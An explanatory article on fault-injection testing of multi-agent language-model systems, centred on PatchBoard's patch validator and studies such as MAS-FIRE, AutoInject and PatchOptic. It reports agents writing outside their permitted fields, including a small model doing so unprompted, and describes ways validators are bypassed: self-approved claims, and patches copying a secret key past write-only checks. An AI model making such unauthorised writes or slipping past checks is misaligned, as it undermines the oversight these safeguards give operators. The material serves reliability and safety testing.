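# Fault injection for multi-agent language-model systems: testing invalid JSON, unauthorised writes, false claims and oscillating loops

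## What is fault injection, and what does it test in a team of language-model agents?

Fault injection tests a system by deliberately introducing a known error while the system runs and observing how the system handles it. Engineers have long used this method on computer hardware. They force wrong voltages onto the pins of a chip, or expose the chip to heavy-ion radiation, and check whether the machine's error detection works. Researchers now apply it to teams of language-model agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, calls tools such as a search engine, and hands its results to other agents. The injected error is usually a short piece of text: a garbled update to the team's shared notes, a change that the sender had no right to make, a false statement, or a series of updates that keep undoing one another.

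Engineers inject faults instead of waiting for them mostly for practical reasons. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer explain in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (1997) that failures in a large system are hard to recreate, and that the damage often becomes visible long after the cause. When testers inject a fault, they know what went wrong, where and when, so they can test how much of it the system catches. Hsueh and colleagues also report results from Xception, a tool from the University of Coimbra that injected faults into a working processor. For some parts of the processor, up to 73% of the injected faults led to wrong results that nothing detected.

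With language-model agents, as with other systems, fault injection covers only the faults that the tester thought to inject, and it does not estimate how often faults arise in ordinary use. For example, a test may show that a team of agents blocks every garbled update without showing how often the agents produce them.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech mixes up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

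Suppose an agent reads a page about a bridge that opened in 1932 and copies the year as 1923. The copying mistake is the fault, and the wrong year in the team's notes is the error. If the finished report gives the year as 1923, that is a failure. But if another agent corrects the notes first, or the report never needs the year, the error causes no failure. Avizienis and colleagues stress that this is true of many errors.

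The chain also repeats from one component to the next. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, names its links: activation turns a fault into an error, propagation carries the error to a failure, and causation makes that failure a fault for whatever depends on the failed part. Agent teams work largely by passing output from one agent to another, so when one agent fails by producing a wrong output, that output becomes a fault for the next. A tester can therefore plant the wrong output directly, without altering the first agent's reasoning, because the agents downstream receive the same text either way.

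### Messages, blackboards and the point of commitment

Many agent teams coordinate by sending messages in ordinary language. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), who present a fault-injection framework for such teams in *MAS-FIRE*, point out that a team's state lies in the meaning of its conversation, so a failure seldom shows up as a crash. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, describe a case in which a message loses some of its evidence on the way but remains readable, and the verifying agent accepts what is left.

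Other teams work through a shared record that each agent reads and updates. Artificial-intelligence researchers call this design a blackboard, and it is much older than language models. The name comes from the image of specialists who gather round a board and add to it whenever they have something to contribute. Nii (1986) traced the design's history and early systems in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*. The specialists were separate programs called "knowledge sources", and the board could be their only channel of communication, as the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI, 2012) noted in describing its OPUS software.

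On the simplest kind of blackboard, whatever an agent writes is immediately available to every other agent, with no check on whether it belongs there. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a shared-record design for language-model agents, adds that check. An agent can only propose an update, which a validator then accepts or rejects. The validator is ordinary program code, not another language model. Accepted updates become part of the committed state, the record that later agents treat as settled, while rejected ones are logged and leave that record unchanged.

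That gate is the natural place to measure. Until a mistake passes the gate, it is only one agent's bad suggestion, but afterwards every agent that reads the field may build on it. Testers can also count failures there, because each injected update either enters the committed state or does not. The share that enters is the contamination rate. Code makes the decision, so the same update checked against the same record always gets the same verdict, which is not guaranteed with a language model. A team that only exchanges messages has no such gate, so testers have to infer from later behaviour whether an agent accepted the bad content as fact.

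### The shared record and its rules

A small example makes the gate concrete. Three agents have to find out when a bridge opened. A collector looks for sources and appends them to the record. An extractor reads the sources and appends claims. A verifier compares each claim with its source, and it alone may change a claim's status. The roles and their permissions follow an illustration by Zhang and colleagues; the bridge is invented. After the first few steps the committed state looks like this:

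```json
{
  "query": "When did the Harrow Lane bridge open?",
  "evidence": [
    { "id": "e1", "text": "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1932." }
  ],
  "claims": [
    { "id": "c1", "text": "The bridge opened in 1932.",
      "source": "e1", "status": "unverified" }
  ]
}
```

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a plain-text format for structured data. Curly brackets enclose an object (a set of named values), and square brackets enclose an array (an ordered list). The format's standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), requires every parser (the code that reads JSON text into a program) to accept all text that follows the grammar. It also lets parsers accept text that does not, so one parser may read broken output that another rejects.

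Grammar alone would allow a claim with no text, or a status of 7. A schema rules these out. It is a machine-checkable description of the fields and value types that the record may contain. The part that covers a single claim could be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["id", "text", "source", "status"],
  "properties": {
    "id":     { "type": "string" },
    "text":   { "type": "string" },
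    "source": { "type": "string" },
    "status": { "enum": ["unverified", "supported", "unsupported"] }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

In the JSON Schema (2020) specification, keywords such as "type" set requirements for a document. Here "enum" lists the only permitted values, and the last line forbids fields not listed in the schema.

Agents change the record by sending a patch, which is a list of small edits, instead of rewriting the whole record each time. *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch* (Bryan and Nottingham, 2013) defines the format. Each edit names an operation and a path to the place where it applies. The example uses three of the format's six operations: "add", "replace" and "test". List positions are counted from zero, so "/claims/0/status" is the status of the first claim. A hyphen at the end of a path means the end of the list.

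The validator also needs to know who may write where. A write contract is the list of fields that a given role is allowed to change:

| Role | Permitted change | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | Append a source | `/evidence/-` |
| Extractor | Append a claim | `/claims/-` |
| Verifier | Replace the status of a claim | `/claims/*/status` |

The asterisk stands for any position in the list. Each new claim has its own status field, so an extractor could append a claim already labelled "supported" without writing to the verifier's path. The example therefore adds a rule that every new claim must start as "unverified".

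With all this in place, the verifier reads e1, finds that it backs c1, and sends a valid update:

```json
[
  { "op": "test",    "path": "/claims/0/status", "value": "unverified" },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/claims/0/status", "value": "supported" }
]
```

The first line guards against stale information. If another update has changed the status since the verifier read it, the test fails and, under the standard, the whole patch fails with it. PatchBoard's validator runs five checks before it commits anything. It checks that the patch is readable and uses permitted operations, that its paths fall within the sender's write contract, that it applies cleanly to a temporary copy of the record, that the resulting copy satisfies the schema, and that the change respects any extra rules, such as the one about new claims. The validator does not check whether a claim is true.

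### Four faults against the same record

Malformed output is the simplest fault to build. The tester cuts an extractor's patch off in the middle, as happens when a model reaches its length limit:

```text
[ { "op": "add", "path": "/claims/-", "value": { "id": "c2", "text": "The bri
```

No closing quotation mark or bracket follows, so the parser should stop it. A subtler version is perfectly good JSON with a number where the schema demands text:

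```json
[ { "op": "add", "path": "/claims/-",
    "value": { "id": "c2", "text": 1932, "source": "e1", "status": "unverified" } } ]
```

Together, the two versions test the parser and the schema. Testers should count them separately, because a system can have a strict parser and no schema.

An unauthorised write can be flawless in form. Take the verifier's valid update from above, leave every character as it is, and send it in the extractor's name:

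```json
[
  { "op": "test",    "path": "/claims/0/status", "value": "unverified" },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/claims/0/status", "value": "supported" }
]
```

The extractor has now approved its own claim. A schema check cannot catch this. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for a future internet standard, requires the verdict to depend only on the schema and the input, so the check cannot take the sender's identity into account. This fault tests the permissions, and the test means little unless the system can reliably identify which agent sent each message.

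For the false claim, the extractor stays within its contract and appends an ordinary-looking entry:

```json
[ { "op": "add", "path": "/claims/-",
    "value": { "id": "c2", "text": "The bridge opened in 1923.",
               "source": "e1", "status": "unverified" } } ]
```

The patch passes all five checks, as it should, because "unverified" is an accurate label for a claim that nobody has examined. The error occurs if the verifier then changes the status of c2 to "supported", although e1 gives the year as 1932. In this example the verifier, not the validator, checks claims against the evidence, so this fault tests the verifier, a language model that can itself be wrong. Before the run, the tester has to decide whether contamination occurs when the claim arrives or when it is approved. Here it occurs on approval. A claim can also be unsupported without being false. For example, the evidence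 doesn't mention lanes, so a claim that the bridge has two lanes would be unsupported even if it were true.

A loop differs from all of these in that no single update need be wrong. Here the verifier changes its mind about c1, and then changes it again:

```json
[ { "op": "replace", "path": "/claims/0/status", "value": "supported" } ]
[ { "op": "replace", "path": "/claims/0/status", "value": "unverified" } ]
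[ { "op": "replace", "path": "/claims/0/status", "value": "supported" } ]
[ { "op": "replace", "path": "/claims/0/status", "value": "unverified" } ]
```

In an oscillation, each patch is readable, permitted and valid, but every second patch returns the record to its starting state. A loop can also repeat a no-op, an update that leaves the state unchanged, such as replacing "unverified" with "unverified". If the system calls the verifier whenever it finds an unverified claim, the oscillation keeps triggering new calls, which cost money, until something intervenes. Injecting a loop tests the stopping rule, which has to compare states over time. A higher score is better for loops because it counts the injections that end in a halt, whereas the score for the first three faults counts the injections that get through.

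### Why success on the final task is not enough

Checking only whether the team still gets the right answer can miss the damage a fault causes. In the bridge example, suppose the verifier approves both c1 and c2, and the agent writing the report happens to use c1. The answer is 1932 and the run passes, but the record now holds two contradictory approved dates, and an agent working on the next task could use either one.

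Runs like this are common enough to distort a result. Zhou and colleagues injected communication faults into agent teams on 100 tasks and traced the effects. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their targets, 1,457 (about 9%) had a recorded effect on the team's later work, but the team still succeeded. A tester who looked only at final answers could not have distinguished those runs from ones in which the fault had no effect. Jia and colleagues similarly point out that a good outcome may reflect a robust design or a "lucky retry", and that a developer cannot tell which from the outcome alone.

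Final failure is also hard to interpret. Language models make mistakes on clean runs too, so a wrong answer after an injection may have nothing to do with the injected fault. The point of failure is often hard to locate as well. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records gave no immediate sign of failure. The final score is still needed because the other counts don't measure whether the team finishes its work. For example, a validator that rejected every update would have a contamination rate of zero, but its team would never complete a task.

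## What happened when all these faults were injected into three shared-state designs?

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues injected malformed output, unauthorised writes, false claims and loops into PatchBoard, which they had designed, and into two simpler shared records. PatchBoard blocked every malformed or unauthorised update and stopped 96% of the loops, but it accepted 43% of the false claims. The fault test was a small part of a study of whether the design helps agents finish their work. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, PatchBoard completed 84.6% of 630 episodes, against 61.6% for Flock and 30.8% for LangGraph, two existing frameworks for agent teams.

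### How PatchBoard decides what to commit

Before any other agent starts, a language-model agent called the Architect writes a blueprint for the task. The blueprint contains the schema, the write contracts, the rules for which agent works next, and a limit on how much of the record each agent sees. Ordinary program code, which Zhang and colleagues call the kernel, then checks the form of the blueprint, shows each agent its part of the record, collects the agent's patch and runs the validator on it. Only the kernel can change the committed state.

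The kernel commits only patches that pass all five of the validator's checks: syntax, the sender's permissions, a trial on a temporary copy, the schema and any extra rules (invariants).

The syntax check rejects text that does not parse, such as the bridge patch that broke off mid-word. It also rejects operations outside a short permitted list. Agents may add, replace and test, but PatchBoard disables "remove" by default, so most agents cannot delete anything, even with a well-formed patch.

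Authorisation compares each path with the sender's write contract. This is where the extractor's attempt to approve its own claim fails.

A patch can pass both checks and still fail because its target doesn't exist. Suppose the verifier tries to replace "/claims/7/status" when the record holds a single claim. The verifier's contract allows that path, but there is no such claim, so the patch fails when the kernel applies it to the temporary copy. Similarly, the patch standard makes it an error to add "/a/b" to a document that has no "a", a rule Bickel (2015) quotes in *RFC Errata*.

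If the patch applies, the kernel checks the changed copy against the schema, which would reject a claim whose text is the number 1932. A schema describes only one version of the record, but an invariant can cover the old record, the patch and the new record together. The bridge example's rule that new claims start as "unverified" is therefore an invariant.

The kernel logs each committed patch along with its sender, the event that prompted the call and a hash of the new state. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and identical records have identical hashes. For each rejected patch, the kernel logs the failed check and the reason. The agent can see recent rejection reasons on a later turn and try again. Other agents do not react to a rejected patch, because the kernel schedules new work only from committed changes.

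### The injections and the results

Zhang and colleagues compared PatchBoard with a plain blackboard and a "structured JSON" blackboard. They injected 200 instances of each fault into each design, for a total of 3,000 injections. They counted malformed output as two separate faults, text that is not valid JSON and updates with a wrong path or a wrong type of value. The study's default model was the December 2025 version of Alibaba Cloud's qwen-plus. They set its temperature to 0, which reduces random variation between runs by making the model choose the most probable next word each time.

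| Injected fault | Plain blackboard | Structured JSON blackboard | PatchBoard | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.00 | Lower |
| Bad path or type | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.00 | Lower |
| Unauthorised write | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.00 | Lower |
| False claim | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.43 | Lower |
| Loop (share halted) | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.96 | Higher |

Structure alone helped most with errors of form. Contamination from invalid JSON fell from 0.81 on the plain blackboard to 0.23 on the structured one, and contamination from bad paths and types fell from 0.76 to 0.18. This is roughly as expected, because code that has to place a value in a particular field will fail on much of the bad input. But a strict parser would have rejected all of the invalid JSON, so the structured blackboard may have repaired broken text or stored it in a text field, which accepts any string. Zhang and colleagues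 do not describe either blackboard's acceptance rule, so the cause of the remaining JSON contamination is unknown. In PatchBoard, the syntax check stops invalid JSON. A bad path fails at authorisation or on the temporary copy, and a bad type fails at the schema check.

Structure reduced unauthorised writes much less, from 0.68 to 0.52, as one would expect when a schema takes no account of the sender. Bai and Cai (2026), in *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates*, found a similar pattern in another system that validates patches. They counted the accepted changes that a model had made at the wrong stage of the work or in the wrong part of the record. Mistral 7B, a small model, averaged 9.0 such changes per round of 46 test cases without checks, 5.0 with a schema alone, and zero when code also checked the stage and the part of the record.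 The model made these errors unprompted, so this finding supports a result that otherwise rests on artificial faults.

Loops can get past all five conditions, so PatchBoard's kernel also counts repeated no-ops and compares the hashes of recent states, using a window of three. When the repeats reach a set threshold, the kernel can order a retry, switch to another agent or halt. Zhang and colleagues do not explain what stopped 12% and 39% of the loops on the two blackboards, or how soon a run had to stop to count as halted. The second omission matters because every ALFWorld episode ended after at most 20 steps or 60 seconds, and if the same limits applied to the fault tests, every loop would have stopped eventually.

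### What the zeros test

PatchBoard's three zeros follow from its acceptance rule. The kernel commits a patch only when all five conditions are true, and invalid JSON, a bad path or type, or an unauthorised write makes at least one of them false. If the code implements the rule correctly and nothing bypasses it, the contamination rate must be zero, whichever language model writes the patches. The injections therefore test the code and not the judgement of qwen-plus.

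This also means that the 200 injections behind each zero may be weaker evidence than they appear. The validator always gives the same verdict on the same patch, so 200 copies of one broken patch would amount to a single test. The strength of the evidence depends on how many different ways the injected patches broke the rules, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

Tests of this kind are still worth running, because a rule can have a gap its designers missed. Bai and Cai submitted nine fixed patches, with no model involved, that each drew on a field the sender was not allowed to read. One copied a secret key into a public field. A version of the system that checked only the stage of the work and the sender's write permissions accepted eight of the nine, because they wrote to permitted places and it did not check where they read from. The full validator, which checks both reads and writes,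 rejected all nine.

The zeros also depend on the blueprint. "Unauthorised" means outside the write contract, and in PatchBoard a language model writes the contracts. The kernel checks that the paths in a blueprint exist, but not that the permissions make sense. If the Architect gave the extractor permission to change the status of claims, the extractor could approve its own work and the contamination rate would still be zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that an overly permissive schema weakens the separation between roles, while one that is too sparse may block useful work.

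### Why did 43% of false claims get in?

Zhang and colleagues point out that a false claim can satisfy the schema, which explains why some were accepted but not why the figure was 43%. If every injected claim was well formed and came from an agent with permission to add it, all five conditions held and the validator should have accepted every one, so something else must have stopped the other 57%.

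The most likely candidate is a verifier agent. PatchBoard's ALFWorld team included one, itself a language model, which checked proposed actions before they took effect. In one run, it refused to let another agent put an apple on a dining table because that agent had not yet gone to the table. If a similar verifier examined the injected claims, and only approved claims counted as accepted, then 0.43 measures how often qwen-plus approved something false. Alternatively, some claims may have failed a formal check by accident, or an invariant may have required a source that they lacked. A better model would help lower the rate if a verifier was responsible, but would do little in the other cases.

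The plain blackboard kept out 30% of the false claims although it is the least structured of the three designs, so the agents' own judgement may have helped there too. An ablation, in which researchers remove one component and repeat the test, could settle the question. Zhang and colleagues ran several ablations on ALFWorld and measured their effect on task success and cost, but did not report fault rates for them. PatchBoard's log could also help because it records which check each rejected patch failed, but the published results contain only totals.

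Checks on evidence can narrow the gap a little. *Albilich* (2026), which describes a system for mathematical research with language models, uses a similar rule: a patch is either applied or logged as rejected, and the necessary evidence must be present. Such a rule could stop a claim that cites nothing, but not the claim that the bridge opened in 1923, which cites a real source that gives a different year. Bai and Cai likewise state that their validator does not cover values that are permitted but wrong. In one of their test cases, a patch can satisfy the schema and still give a customer-support case the wrong risk label.

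Zhang and colleagues also measured unsupported claims that arose without fault injection. They ran 240 examples from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and counted the well-formed claims that lacked sufficient evidence. The three systems in this comparison answered about equally accurately, but Flock had the lowest rate of unsupported claims. Flock has neither PatchBoard's validator nor its write contracts, so strict checks on writes to the shared record are evidently not what keeps claims supported. Zhang and colleagues warn, "Users must not treat schema validity as factual correctness." Flock was not part of the fault-injection test, so we don't know how it would have handled the injected false claims.

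### What does contamination mean on a plain blackboard?

Contamination is straightforward to count for PatchBoard, which has explicit rules about what to reject. A plain blackboard that accepts free text has no rule against storing half a line of JSON, so its 0.81 measures contamination by PatchBoard's rules. Similarly, if any agent may write anywhere, the 0.68 for unauthorised writes reflects the absence of a rule rather than a failed check.

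The figures still show how much broken or out-of-place text reaches the record that later agents read. How much harm that text does depends on what reads it. A language model may ignore a truncated patch, while a program that expects valid JSON may crash. The false-claim row is easier to compare across the three designs, since a statement without evidence is a problem on any board. The loop results are also comparable, provided that all three designs had the same time to stop.

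The plain blackboard's contamination rate for invalid JSON, 0.81, is also puzzling. If the board accepts whatever agents write, the rate should be close to 1.00. Some injections may never have reached the board, or other agents may have cleaned up the text before anyone counted it. The testers may also have asked a model to produce the faults and sometimes got valid output instead. If some faults never arrived, the true contamination rate, counted over applied faults only, is higher than 0.81.

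### What is missing from the study?

Most of these puzzles arise because Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they built the faults or when they introduced them, though they name each fault and say what it is meant to test. How a false claim is built could change the result a great deal. A verifier given the sentence "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1932" should easily reject a claim that it opened in 1923. A false claim about the number of lanes may be harder to reject, because the evidence does not mention lanes. Timing matters as well, since a fault in the last step of a run leaves other agents little chance to notice it.

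*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) describes its faults in much more detail. In its main tests, certain steps lose their evidence with probability 0.65, and a task goes to the least capable agent with probability 0.75. A proposed action is replaced by waiting with probability 0.30, and in a separate condition the verifier's certificates arrive two rounds late. The random draws use fixed keys, so the schedule of faults stays the same even when one system makes more calls than another.

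Without details like these, it is hard to know whether the three designs faced the same faults. They did if the testers inserted identical patches. If the testers prompted a model to misbehave, each design may have received different faults, because PatchBoard's agents see only part of the record. Bai and Cai observed a similar effect in 24 cases they wrote in which the correct response was to reject the patch. With Mistral 7B, their full validator blocked 6 of these per round when the model saw the whole record, but only 3 when it saw just the relevant part. The validator was equally strict both times, but the model wrote different patches because it had seen different things.

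The study also lacks a rejection rate for valid patches. PatchBoard's success on ALFWorld shows that the validator accepts enough valid patches for the team to finish most tasks, but some may have been rejected and forced the team to make extra attempts. Bai and Cai's benchmark includes this check, with 22 of its 46 cases containing a patch that the system should accept.

Zhang and colleagues say in their methods that they report 95% confidence intervals for contamination and halt rates, but the fault table has none. The largest differences in the table are too big to be explained by chance. The difference between 0.70 and 0.66 for false claims on the two blackboards might be due to chance, so there is little basis for concluding that structure alone helped with false claims.

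## How is a controlled injection designed and carried out?

Most of the open questions about PatchBoard's results concern choices a tester can make and write down before the first run. The tester states which safeguard the fault should test, chooses where the fault enters and what triggers it, and changes only one thing. The logs must then show that the fault arrived and what the system did with it.

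Designing an injection starts with choosing the safeguard to test, because that choice settles what counts as a pass. For example, "the schema check rejects a new claim whose text is a number" gives a pass condition, while "see how the team copes with bad output" does not. The condition also names the check that should reject the claim, because another check could reject it for an unrelated reason. If the validator rejects the patch because its path is misspelled, the bad claim stays out of the record, but the schema check has not been tested.

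### Where should the fault enter?

An injected fault tests only the safeguards between where it enters the system and where it would do damage. In the bridge example, a tester could change 1932 to 1923 at several points, each of which would test a different set of safeguards.

| Boundary | What the tester changes | What can still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The page that the collector's search returns | The collector, if it compares several sources |
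| Message between agents | A note to the extractor, if the agents also write to each other | The extractor, then the verifier |
| Model response | The raw text from the extractor's model | Code that parses or retries responses, then the verifier |
| Proposed update | The extractor's patch on its way to the validator | The verifier |

The validator does not appear in the last column because a wrong year breaks none of its rules. If the same patch had a broken bracket instead, the validator would appear in the last two rows.

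The choice of boundary can reverse the correct verdict. If the false year, 1923, enters in the search result, the claim matches the evidence and a verifier that compares them should approve it. If the false year enters in the proposed update, it contradicts e1 and the verifier should reject it. To test the verifier, the tester therefore has to leave the evidence unchanged. The tester could also write the false claim directly into the committed state, but that bypasses the validator and tests only the agents that read the record later.

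Existing tools inject faults at different boundaries. AgentChaos, which offers 65 fault configurations, changes the model's responses as they travel over the network, so the agents' code doesn't need to change. If it truncates a response, that response still passes through any repair or retry code before it becomes a patch, so a low contamination rate may be due to that code rather than the validator.

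*AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. Its tests covered twelve fault types and five agent configurations. When a tool failed to execute properly, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 tests on average, depending on the fault. They passed only 4.2 to 5.2 for data-quality faults, where the wrong data looks like a normal result and there is no error message.

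*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, which can inject faults into model calls, tool calls, and the sending and receiving of messages. It has no built-in hook for proposed updates to a shared record, but users can add their own hooks. A tester would need to add one to repeat PatchBoard's experiment with llmmas-otel, because PatchBoard's faults are all bad updates.

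### Fifteen faults in three agent teams

Jia and colleagues built MAS-FIRE (February 2026) around three ways of inserting a fault, none of which requires changes to a team's internal design.

| Mechanism | Faults |
|---|---|
| Prompt modification | Ambiguous role, blind trust in another agent, conflicting instructions, vague instructions |
| Response rewriting | Unworkable plan, missing key information, hallucination, wrong tool, wrong parameter value, wrong parameter format, lost memory, overlong context |
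| Message rerouting | Message returned to its sender (cycle), message sent many times (storm), message sent to unrelated agents |

The experiments covered three teams of agents, each tested with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT's agents write code in a fixed sequence of steps and share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends faulty answers back for correction. In Camel, two agents work through shopping tasks on a simulated website.

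For each fault *f*, the robustness score is the share of normally solvable tasks that the team still solves:

RS(*f*) = tasks solved under fault *f* ÷ tasks solved without faults

The hallucination fault replaces correct facts with plausible false ones, removes words such as "likely", or adds invented reasoning steps. With DeepSeek-V3 and no injected faults, MetaGPT solved 89% of 164 programming tasks, or about 146. Under the hallucination fault it scored 23.29%, which corresponds to 34 of those 146. GPT-5 scored 45.34% under the same fault, and Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to its tendency to compare what it receives with the original task.

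Format errors, such as missing brackets or wrong data types in a tool call, did much less damage. The call usually fails at once with an error that prompts a retry. MetaGPT and Table-Critic generally scored above 90% on format errors, while Camel, which lacks comparable error handling, scored lower.

The team's structure also affected the results. An unworkable plan cut MetaGPT's score to 43.84% with DeepSeek-V3 because each step depends on the one before. Table-Critic stayed above 89% with both models because its judge could send the plan back.

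MetaGPT scored above 93% on message cycles because ordinary code filters out the returned messages before any agent has to handle them. This result is weak evidence about loops in general, because Jia and colleagues could test cycles only in MetaGPT. The other two systems have no communication module to inject them into. A returned message is also easier to recognise than a loop in which two agents keep reversing each other's edits in new words.

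All these scores come from a single run per task. A team that solved a task once may fail it the next time by chance, so the score could fall below 100% even if the injected fault is harmless. The problem is probably worst for Camel, which solved only 37.8% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 33.0% with DeepSeek-V3 without an injected fault. A second set of clean runs, scored in the same way, would show how far the score falls by chance alone.

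### What sets the fault off?

The simplest trigger is a rule, such as "the first time the extractor proposes a new claim". In llmmas-otel, a rule can refer to the phase of work, the acting agent, or the sender and recipient of a message. Such a rule injects the fault at the same point in every run that reaches it.

Other testers leave the timing to chance. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) draws a random number at each tool call to decide whether to inject a fault and which one. AutoInject, an older tool from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024), has two settings. P_m is the probability that it corrupts a given message from the faulty agent, and P_e is the share of lines or sentences it corrupts in that message. The defaults are 1.0 and 0.2, so every message from that agent has about a fifth of its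 lines wrong. With both at 0.2, about 4% of the agent's lines are wrong (0.2 × 0.2).

The two settings affect performance differently, which a single overall error rate would hide. Huang and colleagues found that raising the proportion of faulty messages (P_m) hurt performance more than raising the rate of errors within each message (P_e). When P_m was 0.2 and P_e rose from 0.4 to 0.6, three of the six teams did better because the errors had become so obvious that other agents asked for corrections.

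Random triggers also expose long tasks to more faults. If each step has probability *p* of a fault, the chance of at least one fault in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.2, the chance is 49% for a task of three steps and 89% for one of ten. A team that takes more steps therefore faces a harder test, even when *p* is the same.

Using the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" sequence, does not ensure that two teams face the same faults if they make different numbers of calls. Suppose the sequence begins 0.62, 0.11, 0.85, 0.40, and the injector draws one number per call and injects a fault whenever the number is below 0.2. In team A, the collector, the extractor and the verifier each make one call, so the extractor draws 0.11 and gets the fault. In team B, the collector needs a second attempt, which draws 0.11 and gets the fault instead, while the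 extractor draws 0.85 and runs normally.

Keyed randomness avoids the shift by calculating each number from a description of the event instead of taking the next one in a sequence:

*u* = hash(seed, task, role, proposal number, fault type), scaled to lie between 0 and 1

The injector injects the fault if *u* < *p*. The extractor's first proposal now gets the same *u* in both teams, however many calls the collector makes. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* uses keyed draws for this reason. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) also derives a separate seed for each potential fault from the task, trial, step and other details, including the method under test. For a strict comparison, the key should leave out the system's name, because otherwise each system can get a different fault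 schedule.

Keyed randomness fixes the schedule of faults, but not how many occur. If one team's extractor never makes a second proposal, a fault planned for that proposal cannot occur.

### Should a rule or a language model write the fault?

A few lines of code can cut a patch off after 60 characters or turn a text value into a number. The result is the same every time, and the tester knows exactly what changed. But such code is poor at writing a false claim that sounds as if it came from the evidence. Jia and colleagues therefore used ordinary code to break the JSON, delete parts of the conversation history and reroute messages, and used GPT-5-mini to write the hallucinations and the unworkable plans.

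*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) directly compared rule-based faults with faults written by language models. It tested them in OpenStack, a cloud platform for running virtual machines and storage, not in agent teams. A rule-based tool called ProFIPy made small, predefined changes to the source code, such as leaving out a function call. Two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, wrote faulty versions of functions after training on 5,007 real bugs. The researchers ran 122 scenarios, each with one altered function.

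The fairest comparison covers the 37 functions that all three injectors altered. The injectors caused similar numbers of visible failures (19 for ProFIPy, 18 for DeepSeek-Coder and 22 for Qwen2.5-Coder), but the kinds of failure differed. The table shows the 20 of these functions that are in Nova, the part of OpenStack that manages virtual machines.

| Outcome on 20 shared Nova functions | ProFIPy | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
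|---|---|---|---|
| Service crashed at start-up | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Operation reported success but left an unusable result | 7 | 2 | 4 |

De Rosa and colleagues link this pattern to the size of the changes. The models often rewrote several statements at once, which tended to stop the service immediately, while ProFIPy's smaller changes more often let it keep running with an internal error. The experiment covered only 20 functions, so the exact counts could easily differ in another one. Even so, the results show that a generated fault may be realistic in its details but too disruptive to test whether a system notices errors that don't stop it.

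Large edits also make the result hard to interpret. Suppose a tester asks a model to make the bridge claim false, and the model returns "The bridge opened in 1923, according to the city archive", with a source called e9. The year is wrong, the archive is invented, and e9 does not exist. If the system rejects the patch, the missing source may be the only reason. The automatic checks in the OpenStack study established that each generated function would run, but not that it contained exactly one change.

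Some faults need two changes to have any effect. For the blind-trust fault in Table-Critic, Jia and colleagues told the judge to accept the other agent's answers without checking them and planted errors in that agent's reasoning. The robustness score was 6.32% with GPT-5 and 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3, apparently because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more closely. To separate the effects of the two changes, a tester would also need runs with only the planted errors and runs with only the changed instruction.

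The model may also choose faults for their effect. *Aegis* (2025), which generates labelled examples of failures, instructs the injecting model to make the original task fail. This helps to build a collection of failures, but it would bias an estimate of how many faults a safeguard catches, because the model tries to select faults that the safeguard will miss.

Telling an agent to misbehave gives the tester even less control. Huang and colleagues tried this with AutoTransform, which rewrites an agent's instructions so that the agent makes subtle mistakes. Agents based on GPT-3.5 sometimes made no mistakes, or gradually lost track of the instruction as other agents asked for corrections. The researchers developed AutoInject, which alters the finished message, to control the number and type of errors exactly.

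For a shared record, a sensible compromise is to have a model draft false claims before the experiment, have a person check that each contains a single error, and save the text. Every system under test then receives the same claims. De Rosa and colleagues similarly recommend using models to discover useful faults, then turning the best ones into fixed rules. They also advise keeping the prompt, the generation settings, every attempt and the reasons for accepting or rejecting it, since the same model may write something else next time.

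### Did the fault arrive?

A scheduled fault may never reach its target. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected faults into calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the 450 runs meant to contain faults, 55 (12.2%) received none. The agent made no tool call in 29 of these runs, and in the other 26 the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never fired.

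Runs in which an agent answered from memory and never called a tool made the agents look more robust than they were. Iannillo and colleagues found that the average task-completion score fell by 60% with these runs included and by 67% without them. Leaving them out isn't a perfect remedy, because agents that never call a tool may also differ in other ways, so reporting both figures is safest.

Automatic recovery may also hide a fault after it is injected. For this reason, *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose cloud failures, checks the state of the system after each injection. It rejects a case that still fails this check after three attempts at correction. In a system with a shared record, a retry layer could similarly discard the altered patch and request another from the model before anything reaches the validator.

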